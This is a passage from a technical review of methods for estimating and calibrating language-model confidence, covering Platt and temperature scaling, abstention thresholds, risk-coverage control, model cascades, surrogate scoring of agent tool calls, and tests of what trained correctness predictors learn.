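| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | 75% | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.554 |

Platt scaling worked in all three cases. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008. But a low ECE can mean little, as the last column of the table shows. Gemma3-1B's stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the corrected score was probably close to the model's average accuracy for every answer.

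A predictor that is already well calibrated may not need recalibration. Across eight target models on TriviaQA, temperature scaling and spline calibration lowered the average ECE of Xiao and colleagues' predictors by less than 0.003, while isotonic regression raised it by 0.005 and Platt scaling by 0.013. The Platt result is surprising, since $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ would have left the scores unchanged. Xiao and colleagues write that Platt scaling compresses the scores directly, which suggests that they applied it to the scores rather than their log odds. In that case, no choice of $a$ and $b$ could leave all the scores unchanged.

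Recalibration was more useful for the overconfident predictors trained with small batches. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers, spline calibration reduced the ECE of the predictor trained with a batch size of 4 from 0.066 to 0.010, but reduced the ECE of the one trained with a batch size of 16 only to 0.022.

Small differences like these are easy to overinterpret because ECE estimates can be imprecise. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and reports one ECE of 0.045 after Platt scaling, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.099.

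### When to answer

Suppose that a right answer is worth $b$, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining is worth nothing. (This $b$ has nothing to do with the constant in Platt scaling.) If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of giving it is $pb - (1-p)c$. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

With $b = 1$ and $c = 4$, the threshold is 0.8. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same rule in reverse to set test scores. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above $t$, the test should give one point for a right answer and deduct $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one.

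Abstaining often has its own value $v$, which changes the threshold to $(c+v)/(b+c)$. For instance, if a question the model abstains on goes to a person who always finds the right answer but costs 0.5 per question, abstaining is worth $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the threshold rises to 0.9.

The rule works only if the score is a true probability. If a predictor is overconfident by 0.1 throughout, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 70% of the time. With $b = 1$ and $c = 4$, those answers lose an average of half a point each.

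The total loss can be large. If 1,000 answers have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, 400 of them score above 0.8, with an average score of 0.9. The operator gives those 400 answers and expects to gain $400 \times (5 \times 0.9 - 4) = 200$ points. Their true accuracy is 0.8, so the actual gain is zero, the same as never answering. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would have kept 200 answers with an accuracy of 0.85, for a gain of 50 points. The AUROC does not reflect this loss, because the scores still put the answers in the right order.

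### Risk and coverage

Many operators can't put a price on a mistake but can say what error rate they would tolerate. For a threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}|}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : s_i \ge \tau,\; y_i = 0\}|}{|\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}|}.$$

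In the ten-answer example from the start, answering only at a score of 0.9 gives 50% coverage and 20% risk, while answering everything gives 100% coverage and 40% risk. The operator computes coverage and risk for every possible threshold on held-out answers and picks the lowest threshold with an acceptable risk. This procedure doesn't require calibrated scores, and a strictly increasing correction to the scores wouldn't change the available combinations of risk and coverage.

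With a threshold of 0.8 on a calibrated score, the risk is below 20%, because an answer right at the threshold has a 20% chance of being wrong and the other accepted answers have higher scores. For Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, Shen's procedure set a threshold of 0.702, and the risk on the test questions was 14.2%.

Xiao and colleagues tested their predictors this way on Llama3-70B, a model from 2024. At a risk of 5%, the predictor trained on eight models' records allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence, and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on a single model's record. Llama3-70B's own confidence, measured by P(True), was a weak baseline, with an AUROC of only 0.584 on MMLU. The 10.8% gain better indicates how much the extra records add, although some of it may come from the longer training.

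### Sending hard questions to a stronger model

When the score is too low, the system can pass the question to a more expensive model instead of abstaining, an arrangement called a cascade. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early example with a learned scorer. The task in its main case study was to determine from financial headlines which way the price of gold was moving.

1. GPT-J, a cheap model, answers. DistilBERT, a small encoder, reads the question and the answer and outputs a score. If the score is above 0.96, the system returns the answer.
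2. Otherwise J1-L, another cheap model, answers. The system accepts this answer if its score is above 0.37.
3. Otherwise GPT-4 answers.

This cost 80% less than sending everything to GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because on about 6% of the headlines GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right. The two thresholds probably differ so much because rejecting GPT-J's answer led to another cheap call, while rejecting J1-L's meant paying for GPT-4.

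Later work has also built the scorer into the smaller model. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B to end each answer with a token marking it as confident or unconfident, and sent questions with low-confidence answers to Llama3-70B. Unlike an external predictor, this method requires permission to retrain the smaller model.

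*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared nine scores on five benchmarks using eight models, including Llama 3.1-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

Two of the scores came from external predictors, both linear models on embeddings of the question and the answer. One predicted whether the current model was right, as in FrugalGPT. The other predicted the benefit of escalating, which is the next model's grade minus the current model's. The token score measured how concentrated the current model's token probabilities were, and needed no training. The table shows the gain over the best single model in percentage points.

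| Benchmark | Token score | Predictor of correctness | Predictor of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

The predictor of correctness did worse than the token score on all five benchmarks. The predictor of benefit, which used the same embeddings but a different label, did better than the token score on three.

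Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, explain why the label matters. Escalating helps only if the large model corrects a mistake, and it does harm if the large model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. With $Y_s$ and $Y_\ell$ equal to 1 when the small and large models are right, the expected gain in accuracy is

$$G = P(Y_s = 0,\, Y_\ell = 1) - P(Y_s = 1,\, Y_\ell = 0) = P(Y_\ell = 1) - P(Y_s = 1).$$

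Suppose the small model has a 20% chance of getting one question right and the large model has a 25% chance, while on a second question their chances are 60% and 90%. A system that escalates the least confident answers would send the first question to the large model, raising the chance of a right answer by 0.05. Sending the second would raise it by 0.30. Let $b$ be the value of a right answer, $c$ the harm from a wrong one and $k$ the expense of the extra call, all in the same units. Escalating is worthwhile when $(b+c)\,G > k$, where $G$ is the increase in the chance of a right answer.

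UCCI's proof that a threshold on the small model's error probability minimizes cost assumes that the large model's accuracy is the same whichever questions it gets. That is unlikely when the same questions are hard for both models. Bouchard simulated scores that predicted the current model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.9, then made them depend increasingly on difficulty shared by all the models. On MATH, the gain over escalating questions at random fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, even though the AUROC stayed at 0.9. Question-only predictors are probably the most affected, because much of what they learn may be general difficulty. Builders of routing predictors should therefore grade both models' answers to the same questions and train on the difference.

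### Too few mistakes in the calibration set

If the target model is right 98% of the time, 200 calibration answers contain about four mistakes. That count is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.6% to 5%, and it provides even less information about how the error rate varies with the score. Isotonic regression is especially risky with so few mistakes. If all the highest-scoring answers in the calibration set happen to be right, it gives them a corrected score of exactly 1, and the system will then accept any new answer that scores as high, however harmful a mistake would be.

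The risk measured at a chosen threshold has the same weakness. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that a routing rule by itself doesn't check the error rate among accepted answers. Shen adds a check by using the mistakes in the calibration set to compute a 95% upper confidence limit on that error rate. If $n$ accepted answers contain no mistakes, the limit $r$ solves $(1-r)^n = 0.05$. Showing that the risk is below 5% therefore takes at least 59 accepted answers with no mistakes, or 93 with one. Trying several thresholds on the same data raises these numbers.

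With 200 calibration questions, only 3 of Shen's 22 pairings of model and test passed at a risk limit of 20%, and none passed at 10%. Even Qwen2.5-14B failed at the 10% limit on ARC, where it got 91.8% of the test questions right. At that accuracy, showing that the error rate is below 10% would take roughly 800 graded answers.

The simplest remedy is to grade more randomly chosen answers. If grading is expensive, an operator can grade every answer that scores near the intended threshold and, say, one in ten of the rest, then count each answer from that second group ten times when fitting the correction.

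### Averages that hide a group

A score can be calibrated on average but far off on one kind of question. Suppose that 1,000 answers all have a score of 0.85. 900 of them concern general knowledge and are right 90% of the time, and the other 100 concern law and are right 40% of the time. Overall, 850 are right, so the ECE is zero. But with $b = 1$ and $c = 4$, a system with a threshold of 0.8 answers all the law questions and loses an average of two points on each.

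The best temperature can differ widely between groups. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen found that it was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, so a stated confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.91 on ARC's science questions and 0.56 on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. Across the 14 pairings that temperature scaling could correct, the average ECE was 0.157 with one shared temperature and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each pairing.

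An operator should compare the average score with the accuracy for each subject, language or type of user that matters. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also calibrates separately within clusters of similar cases. Calibrating a group separately requires enough mistakes from that group, so very small groups may be better off with the overall correction and a higher threshold.

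### When the target model changes

An external predictor is fitted to one version of the target model. If an update to that model fixes many old mistakes, the predictor's scores become too low, and if the update introduces new mistakes, some scores become too high. Even models from the same family can need very different corrections. On SimpleQA, the uncorrected P(True) of GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.325, compared with 0.113 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.056 for GPT-4.1-nano.

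Operators can detect such a change by regularly grading a random sample of answers and comparing the sample's accuracy with its average score. With 200 answers and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of more than about five points is worth investigating. If the provider announces an update, it is quicker to run the new version on the saved calibration questions and grade its answers.

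If the AUROC has not fallen, refitting the correction and the threshold is enough. Xiao and colleagues needed only 5% of a new dataset to recalibrate a predictor on it. If the AUROC has fallen, the predictor needs new training data, because rescaling can't restore the order of the scores. Some routing systems avoid retraining by taking the target model's past performance as an input. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes one such system, UniRoute, which represents each model by its errors on a set of representative prompts, so it can send questions to a model that didn't exist when the router was trained.

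## Comparing the predictor with methods that need no training

A predictor is worth building only if it beats the scores an operator can get without training anything. The table compares it with the five main scores of this kind.

| Score | What the API must return | Extra calls to the target model | Other computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Token probabilities for the answer | 0 | None |
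| P(True) | The probability of one output token | 1 | None |
| Verbalized confidence | Text | 0 or 1 | None |
| Self-consistency | Text | Usually 4 to 30 | Grouping answers that agree |
| Surrogate model's probability | Text | 0 | Running an open model |
| Trained predictor | Text | 0 | One pass through the predictor |

A P(True) query generates a single token, but the target model has to process the whole question and answer again, as *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* points out. Stated confidence needs no extra call if the prompt asks for it along with the answer. Self-consistency usually takes the most compute, because every extra call generates a full answer.

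These methods still need some graded answers, because their scores also need calibrating. A few hundred are enough, whereas a predictor may need about ten thousand.

### Token probability against a trained classifier

Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, argues that training is often not worthwhile. The paper considers a cascade in which a small local model passes the questions it is likely to get wrong to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trained baseline, a simplified version of the routing system RouteLLM, is a logistic regression on an embedding of the question. It was fitted for each target model to 1,000 graded questions, all from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

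The table shows AUROC on about 950 new MMLU-Pro questions and on 500 questions from TriviaQA, which the classifier had not been trained on.

| Target model | MMLU-Pro: token probability | MMLU-Pro: classifier | TriviaQA: token probability | TriviaQA: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

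The classifier and token probability perform similarly on familiar questions. Token probability is clearly better only for Qwen, and the classifier is slightly better for Llama, which contradicts the abstract's statement that the classifier never outperforms token probability. On unfamiliar questions, the classifier is barely better than guessing.

Nguyen also trained the classifier on smaller samples and concluded that it stops improving after 250 to 500 examples. The results are too erratic to support this. For Qwen, the AUROC was 0.757 with 25 training examples, 0.511 with 50 and 0.620 with about 1,000. The high score with 25 examples was probably luck, but results this noisy don't rule out an improvement with 10,000 examples. If the classifier used the same embeddings as the rest of the system, it had 1,024 weights to fit from 1,000 examples. More data would not have cost much, since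 Nguyen puts the cost of training at about \$25 per target model, and ten times as many examples would cost roughly \$250 at the same rate.

The comparison is also uneven, because the classifier uses only the question, while token probability requires the target model's answer. A self-assessment made before answering is a fairer comparison. Nguyen tested one by asking the target model "Are you confident you can answer this question correctly?" and taking the probability of "yes". The prompt included reference text when a search found a close match. On MMLU-Pro, the self-assessment had an AUROC between 0.562 and 0.638, and the classifier scored higher for all three models. On TriviaQA, the self-assessment did much better, averaging 0.703 against the classifier's 0.546.

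So the classifier's main weakness is transfer. Nguyen didn't train a classifier on TriviaQA, but Zhu and colleagues trained question-only probes on it that reached 0.834. Li and colleagues, who trained models to state their confidence before answering, saw a similar problem in their baselines. These external assessors and probes improved calibration on familiar tasks, but not reliably on code and factual questions.

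Predictors that read both the question and the answer have a mixed record against token probability. In Ulmer and colleagues' tests, APRICOT's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.13 higher, but in Bouchard's cascades a token score did better than a linear predictor of correctness on all five benchmarks. A builder who has token probabilities should therefore use them as a baseline and compare the predictor with them on the same test answers. The test set can't be very small, since even with 931 questions, Nguyen's 95% interval for the difference of about 0.05 on Qwen ran from 0.008 to 0.087.

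However, token probability can be a weak baseline. On MMLU-Pro, the small models were right 35.8% of the time on average, and the stronger model was right 78.7% of the time. When Nguyen sent the 40% of questions with the lowest token probability to the stronger model, accuracy was 55.8%. Sending a random 40% would have given about $35.8 + 0.4 \times 42.9 = 53.0\%$. Selecting by token probability therefore added less than three percentage points over random selection, and the small model had to answer each question first, which took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds.

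It can also fail completely on long answers. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of the whole answer with over 2,000 probes trained on the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The score is 0 for a random ordering of the answers and 1 for a perfect one. The table gives the score for whole-answer probability and the best score among 11 trained methods, some of which also use that probability.

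| Target model and answers | Answer probability | Best trained method, familiar data | Best trained method, one dataset from a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, short | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B, short | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, long | −0.10 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

For short answers, this supports Nguyen's advice to start with token probability, especially if the questions may change. For long answers and summaries, answer probability was no better than chance, and only training on similar data gave a useful score. The total probability of a long answer may be uninformative because many of its words could easily have been different without affecting its accuracy.

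Averaging several scores can do worse than using the best one alone. For Qwen, Nguyen's equal-weight average of all the untrained signals had an AUROC of 0.523, compared with 0.714 for token probability alone. Chauhan and colleagues' combinations usually helped because a classifier learned how much weight to give each score. Training that classifier requires only a few hundred graded answers.

### Borrowing another model's confidence

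When the target model's probabilities are hidden, an operator can use those of an open model instead. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tried the simplest version of this on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 both answered each question. The system returned GPT-4's answer with the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own answer, even if the two answers differed. For example, if GPT-4 chose B and Llama 2 chose C with a probability of 0.4, the score for B was 0.4.

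The surrogate's score can work because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another. Like a question-only predictor's score, it doesn't depend on the target model's answer, whereas Cui and colleagues' imitator takes that answer as input.

Shrivastava and colleagues' main measure was the area under the coverage-accuracy curve, which is not the same as AUROC even though they abbreviate it to AUC. Like the accuracy-rejection area in Pedapati and colleagues' tests, it is an average accuracy over all levels of coverage. If $A(c)$ is the accuracy on the share $c$ of answers with the highest scores, the area is

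$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 A(c)\,dc.$$

Random scores give an area equal to the target model's accuracy, which was 73.5% for GPT-4. A perfect ordering would give about 95%, the average of the earlier formula, $a(1-\ln a)$, over the 12 datasets. The useful range for GPT-4 is therefore 73.5% to about 95%.

| Score for GPT-4's answers | Area under coverage-accuracy curve | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
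| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Llama 2's confidence in its own answer | 82.1% | 0.657 | 0.242 |
| Mixture of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 | 0.123 |
| Mixture using several stated confidences per question | 84.6% | 0.741 | 0.164 |

Llama 2's confidence raised the area by 1.6 points but hardly changed the AUROC. The two measures can move differently because they penalize mistakes differently. Suppose that a wrong answer has rank $u$, where 0 is the top of the ordering and 1 is the bottom. It lowers $A(c)$ at every coverage above $u$, so with $N$ answers

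$$\mathrm{AUC} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0}\ln\frac{1}{u_i}.$$

A mistake ranked in the top 1% by confidence lowers the coverage-accuracy area by $4.6/N$, and one in the middle lowers it by $0.69/N$, almost seven times less. The first mistake lowers AUROC only about twice as much as the second. The coverage-accuracy area therefore suits someone who mainly wants to avoid mistakes among the most trusted answers, but it can't be compared between target models with different accuracies.

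Llama 2's confidence was also worse calibrated than GPT-4's stated confidence. This isn't surprising, since Llama 2's confidence is about its own answers, only 59% of which were right.

The mixture is $(1-\alpha)$ times GPT-4's stated confidence plus $\alpha$ times Llama 2's, with $\alpha = 0.4$. Shrivastava and colleagues chose this value for its average performance across the tasks, so the 83.4% may be slightly optimistic. But the exact value hardly matters, since giving Llama 2's confidence a weight of just 0.1% still reached 83.0%. GPT-4 gave only eight different confidence values across all the datasets, and half of its answers had a score of exactly 0.9, so even this small weight helped by breaking ties.

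The surrogate has to get many of the same questions wrong as the target model. GPT-4's pattern of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.39 with that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but at only 0.19 with that of the 13-billion-parameter version, which was a weaker surrogate. On TruthfulQA, even the larger model's confidence did worse than GPT-4's own stated confidence, with an area of 86.6% against 88.9%.

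Training can improve the confidence estimates obtained from a surrogate model. In *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning*, classifiers that used an open model's hidden states and probabilities consistently beat the average token probability alone. This held for each of three open models used as the surrogate, but the gains were less consistent when the evaluation gave each taxonomic rank equal weight.

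### Surrogates for agents

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as calling a tool to issue a refund. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) use an open model, usually Qwen3-32B, as a surrogate and judge such a call from the surrogate's probabilities. The surrogate reads the request, the tool's description and the proposed call, and can produce four scores.

- Verdict: the surrogate gets the question of whether the call is correct, and the score is its probability of "yes". This is P(True) with a different model as the judge. It takes one pass and one generated token.
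- Teacher forcing: the score is the probability that the surrogate gives to the argument values in the call, such as the order number. It takes one pass and generates nothing.
- Request-PMI: the surrogate computes the probability of the argument values twice, with and without the user's request, and the score is the difference in log probability. This takes two passes.
- Tool-choice competition: the score is how strongly the surrogate prefers the agent's chosen tool to similar ones.

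Request-PMI corrects for values that are likely regardless of what the user wants. Suppose the surrogate gives "quantity: 1" a probability of 0.6 with or without the request. The difference in log probability is zero, so the request provides no evidence for that value. If "color: blue" has a probability of 0.5 with the request and 0.01 without it, the difference is $\ln 50 = 3.9$, which suggests that the agent took the value from the request.

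The method did best where the usual black-box signals were weakest. For two of the agents, 94% to 96% of repeated calls were identical, so self-consistency had little variation to measure. Its AUROC was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the surrogate's scores. On difficult coding problems, a large surrogate's verdict reached 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues don't name the models behind the agents. Scoring a call took about 0.12 to 0.16 seconds with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and can run while the tool is working.

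Each score misses a certain kind of error. When the user had left out a required detail, the verdict's AUROC was 0.517, barely better than chance. Teacher forcing can even score wrong calls higher than right ones, because the surrogate gives the typical call a higher probability when the right call needs an unusual value. An operator needs graded examples of each type of task to find out whether a high score indicates a right or a wrong call, so the method still requires some labels. Combining the scores after correcting their direction avoided the worst failures.

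Some agents' stated confidence did as well as the surrogate's verdict, and self-consistency was competitive for agents whose calls varied more. The surrogate can't detect that a call is wrong if the error depends on a fact missing from the context, such as that someone has already refunded the order.

Judging a whole task is harder than judging one call. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 on software, business and other long tasks. Their baseline, a surrogate's probability for the agent's final action, looked well calibrated but separated successes from failures hardly better than chance, perhaps because the final action gives little evidence of mistakes made many steps earlier.

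Their own method needs neither training nor token probabilities. A language model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, finds evidence for each in the record of the task, and gives each a probability. The score is the product of these probabilities, so three claims at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. This treats the claims as independent, which they may not be. The method had the best calibration and Brier scores on all three benchmarks, and its best version cost \$0.04 to \$0.07 per task. It may be a more relevant baseline than token probability for tasks that take an agent many steps.

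### Stated confidence is not internal confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest score to collect, so researchers may want to use it in place of internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares the two in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered questions from eight classification tasks and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The measure of internal confidence was the probability that the model gave to its chosen option.

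Within a given task, model and prompt, the correlation between the two measures across individual questions averaged only 0.135, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. When Zhang and colleagues averaged both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.483. Settings in which models are surer on average thus tend to have higher ratings, but this helps little in deciding which individual answer to check.

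They compared the ratings with semantic entropy computed from five samples on two tasks with free-form answers. The correlation was near zero for most models on CoQA and usually higher on TriviaQA, where it reached 0.59 for one Llama model.

Much of the problem is that the ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Models trained to follow instructions were also worse calibrated than their base versions, with an average ECE of 0.287 compared with 0.191. Asking for ratings that reflected the model's own probabilities made no significant difference, but after a compliment such as "You are a genius", the average rating rose from 8.43 to 8.81 and the correlation between ratings and token probability fell from 0.27 to 0.13.

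Stated confidence is a poor training label for a predictor of internal confidence, because even a predictor that learned it perfectly would provide little information about the target model's probabilities. It can still be a useful input to a predictor of correctness, since training on graded answers shows how much weight it deserves. In a small test with GPT-4.1-nano, Zhang and colleagues weighted 16 sampled answers by their stated scores, and the accuracy of the vote rose from 73.1% to 78.3%. The prompt should be the same in training and in use. It is also safer to ask for the rating in a separate query that leaves out the rest of the conversation, because a user's praise or criticism could otherwise change the rating.

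P(True) also depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On MMLU, the average P(True) was 0.16 higher and the ECE 0.10 higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, both differences were 0.18. GPT-5.2's P(True) was also higher for answers presented as its own, by 0.08.

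Putting the answer in the user's message therefore improves calibration with no extra work, and a trained predictor should have to beat that version. But the tests didn't measure AUROC, so an operator who recalibrates the scores anyway might gain less.

### Which method to try first

The steps below assume the aim is to predict whether an answer is right. Someone who wants the target model's internal confidence should measure it directly, with token probabilities if the API returns them and repeated samples if it doesn't.

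1. Decide when the score is needed. If it has to come before the answer, train a question-only classifier, provided that there are graded answers and the questions are unlikely to change much. Otherwise, ask the target model whether it can answer.
2. If the API returns token probabilities and the answers are short, start with their average. Add P(True) if one more call is affordable. For long answers, don't rely on average token probability without testing it.
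3. If the API returns only text, ask for a percentage in a separate query, with the answer in the user's message. Look at 100 of the results. If most of them are the same number, use an open model's probability to break the ties.
4. If several extra calls are affordable, sample five answers to each of 50 questions before committing to self-consistency. If nearly all of the samples agree, it isn't worth paying for.
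5. Grade 200 to 300 answers, or more if the target model rarely makes mistakes. Use some of them to calibrate the best score and the rest to test it. If two or more scores are useful, fit a logistic regression to combine them. Mbacke and colleagues point out that this needs no extra sampling if every score comes from a single answer.
6. Train a predictor on the text only if the combined score isn't good enough, several thousand graded answers are available or cheap to collect, and future questions will resemble them. Keep it if it improves the Brier score or AUROC on the same test answers by more than the margin of error, or if it does as well and saves enough calls to pay for the training.
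7. For an agent, use a surrogate to check individual tool calls, and a claim-by-claim review to judge a finished task.

An operator with no graded answers can rank answers by token probability or stated confidence and send the lowest-scoring share to a person or a stronger model. Public questions may help the operator choose the first cut-off. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (2025) found in over 1,500 routing settings that the distribution of scores depended more on the small model and the scoring method than on the dataset. A cut-off chosen this way roughly controls how many answers are sent on, but not how many of the rest are wrong.

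## Testing what the predictor has learned

A high AUROC means that the predictor can separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show how. The predictor may have learned to recognize when the target model is unsure, or which questions are hard for any language model. It may also have learned the right answers and be checking the target model's answers against them.

Which of these is true may not matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer, but it matters to someone choosing between two models, because a score that reflects only how hard a question is for both models can't show which one to use. A predictor that works by answering the question itself will also be of little use on questions that only the target model can answer.

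### Removing inputs

One way to test what a predictor has learned is to retrain it with part of its input removed, as Ulmer and colleagues did with APRICOT. The table gives AUROC for three versions of the input. In the last, the target model reasoned step by step and the predictor's input also included that reasoning.

| Target model and dataset | Question only | Question and answer | Question, answer and reasoning |
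|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna 7B, CoQA | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, reading the answer made no measurable difference. APRICOT had in effect learned which trivia questions GPT-3.5 gets wrong, probably because such a small encoder knows too few facts to catch GPT-3.5's mistakes. In the other three rows the answer raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.12. That is a lot, considering that the training labels were averages over similar questions and depended only partly on the answer itself. (The question-only version ran with settings chosen for the full input, so the real gap may be a little smaller.)

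The gain doesn't show what the encoder found in the answers, which could have been a wrong fact, hesitant wording, or merely a format that the automatic grading rule tends to reject. The results don't support the claim in the paper's main text that step-by-step reasoning brings a further gain. On CoQA, AUROC fell by 0.08 for Vicuna and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 when the reasoning was added. Adding the target model's stated confidence didn't improve AUROC either, although it lowered ECE from 0.06 to 0.03 for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA.

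Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on MMLU with the much larger Qwen3-8B as the predictor and Llama3.1-8B as the target model. Because MMLU is multiple choice, they could also show the predictor only the letter the target model chose. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUROC.

| Input | Trained on one model's record | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.704 / 0.735 | 0.720 / 0.781 |
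| Question and answer letter | 0.745 / 0.810 | 0.789 / 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.792 / 0.857 | 0.820 / 0.890 |

The question alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over guessing in the first column and almost three quarters in the second. Adding the answer letter gives about 0.07 more in both. A letter has no tone or style, so most of this gain probably comes from the predictor's own ability to identify the right option. The predictor could also have learned that the target model picks certain letters too often.

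The rest of the response adds another 0.04 to 0.05. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a plain "4". But the responses often included reasoning, so the predictor may also have detected mistakes in it.

They also removed the target model's name from the prompt of the predictor trained on eight records. They used the version that sees only the answer letter, because the style of a full response could have revealed the model. Accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.763, but AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor could therefore distinguish Llama3.1-8B's right answers from its wrong ones almost as well without being told which model had produced them. One explanation is that the predictor used the name mainly to judge how good the model is overall, which would shift all of its scores up or down without reordering them.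 But such a shift would probably have changed the ECE, which stayed at 0.034.

### Shortcuts in the question

Even a predictor that sees only the question may be learning something less interesting than difficulty. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several features of a dataset that reveal the grade.

- Some questions have several right answers, but the dataset lists only one. If it gives only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader marks "mathematics" wrong, and the predictor learns to expect failure on questions of that kind.
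- The target model may be strong in one subject and weak in another. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B was nearly always right in some subjects and nearly always wrong in others. A predictor could do well there just by recognizing the subject.
- Questions with two options are easier to get right by luck than open-ended ones, so the form of the question predicts the grade.

To measure how much a predictor owes to information about the target model itself, Seo and colleagues subtract the performance that the question alone makes possible:

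$$\text{contribution of the model} \approx A(\text{question and model}) - A(\text{question}),$$

where $A$ is a performance measure such as AUROC. They developed this for predictors that read hidden states, but the idea applies more widely.

The subtraction can understate how much information the target model's internal confidence contains. The model is usually less sure on hard questions, so the question and the model's internal state contain much of the same information, and the formula attributes all of the overlap to the question. Suppose that the question alone gives an AUROC of 0.78, internal confidence alone gives 0.75 and both together give 0.80. The model's contribution is then only 0.02, even though its internal confidence is a good predictor by itself. A small difference shows only that internal confidence adds little information beyond what the question provides.

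### Swapping the predictor and the target model

If a language model has private information about what it knows, a copy of that model trained to predict its own success should do better than a different model trained on the same record. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this advantage "privileged access".

Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. They take this as evidence that Llama has no special advantage in predicting its own success. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been just as accurate, and AUROC gives a more useful comparison.

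| Target model | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

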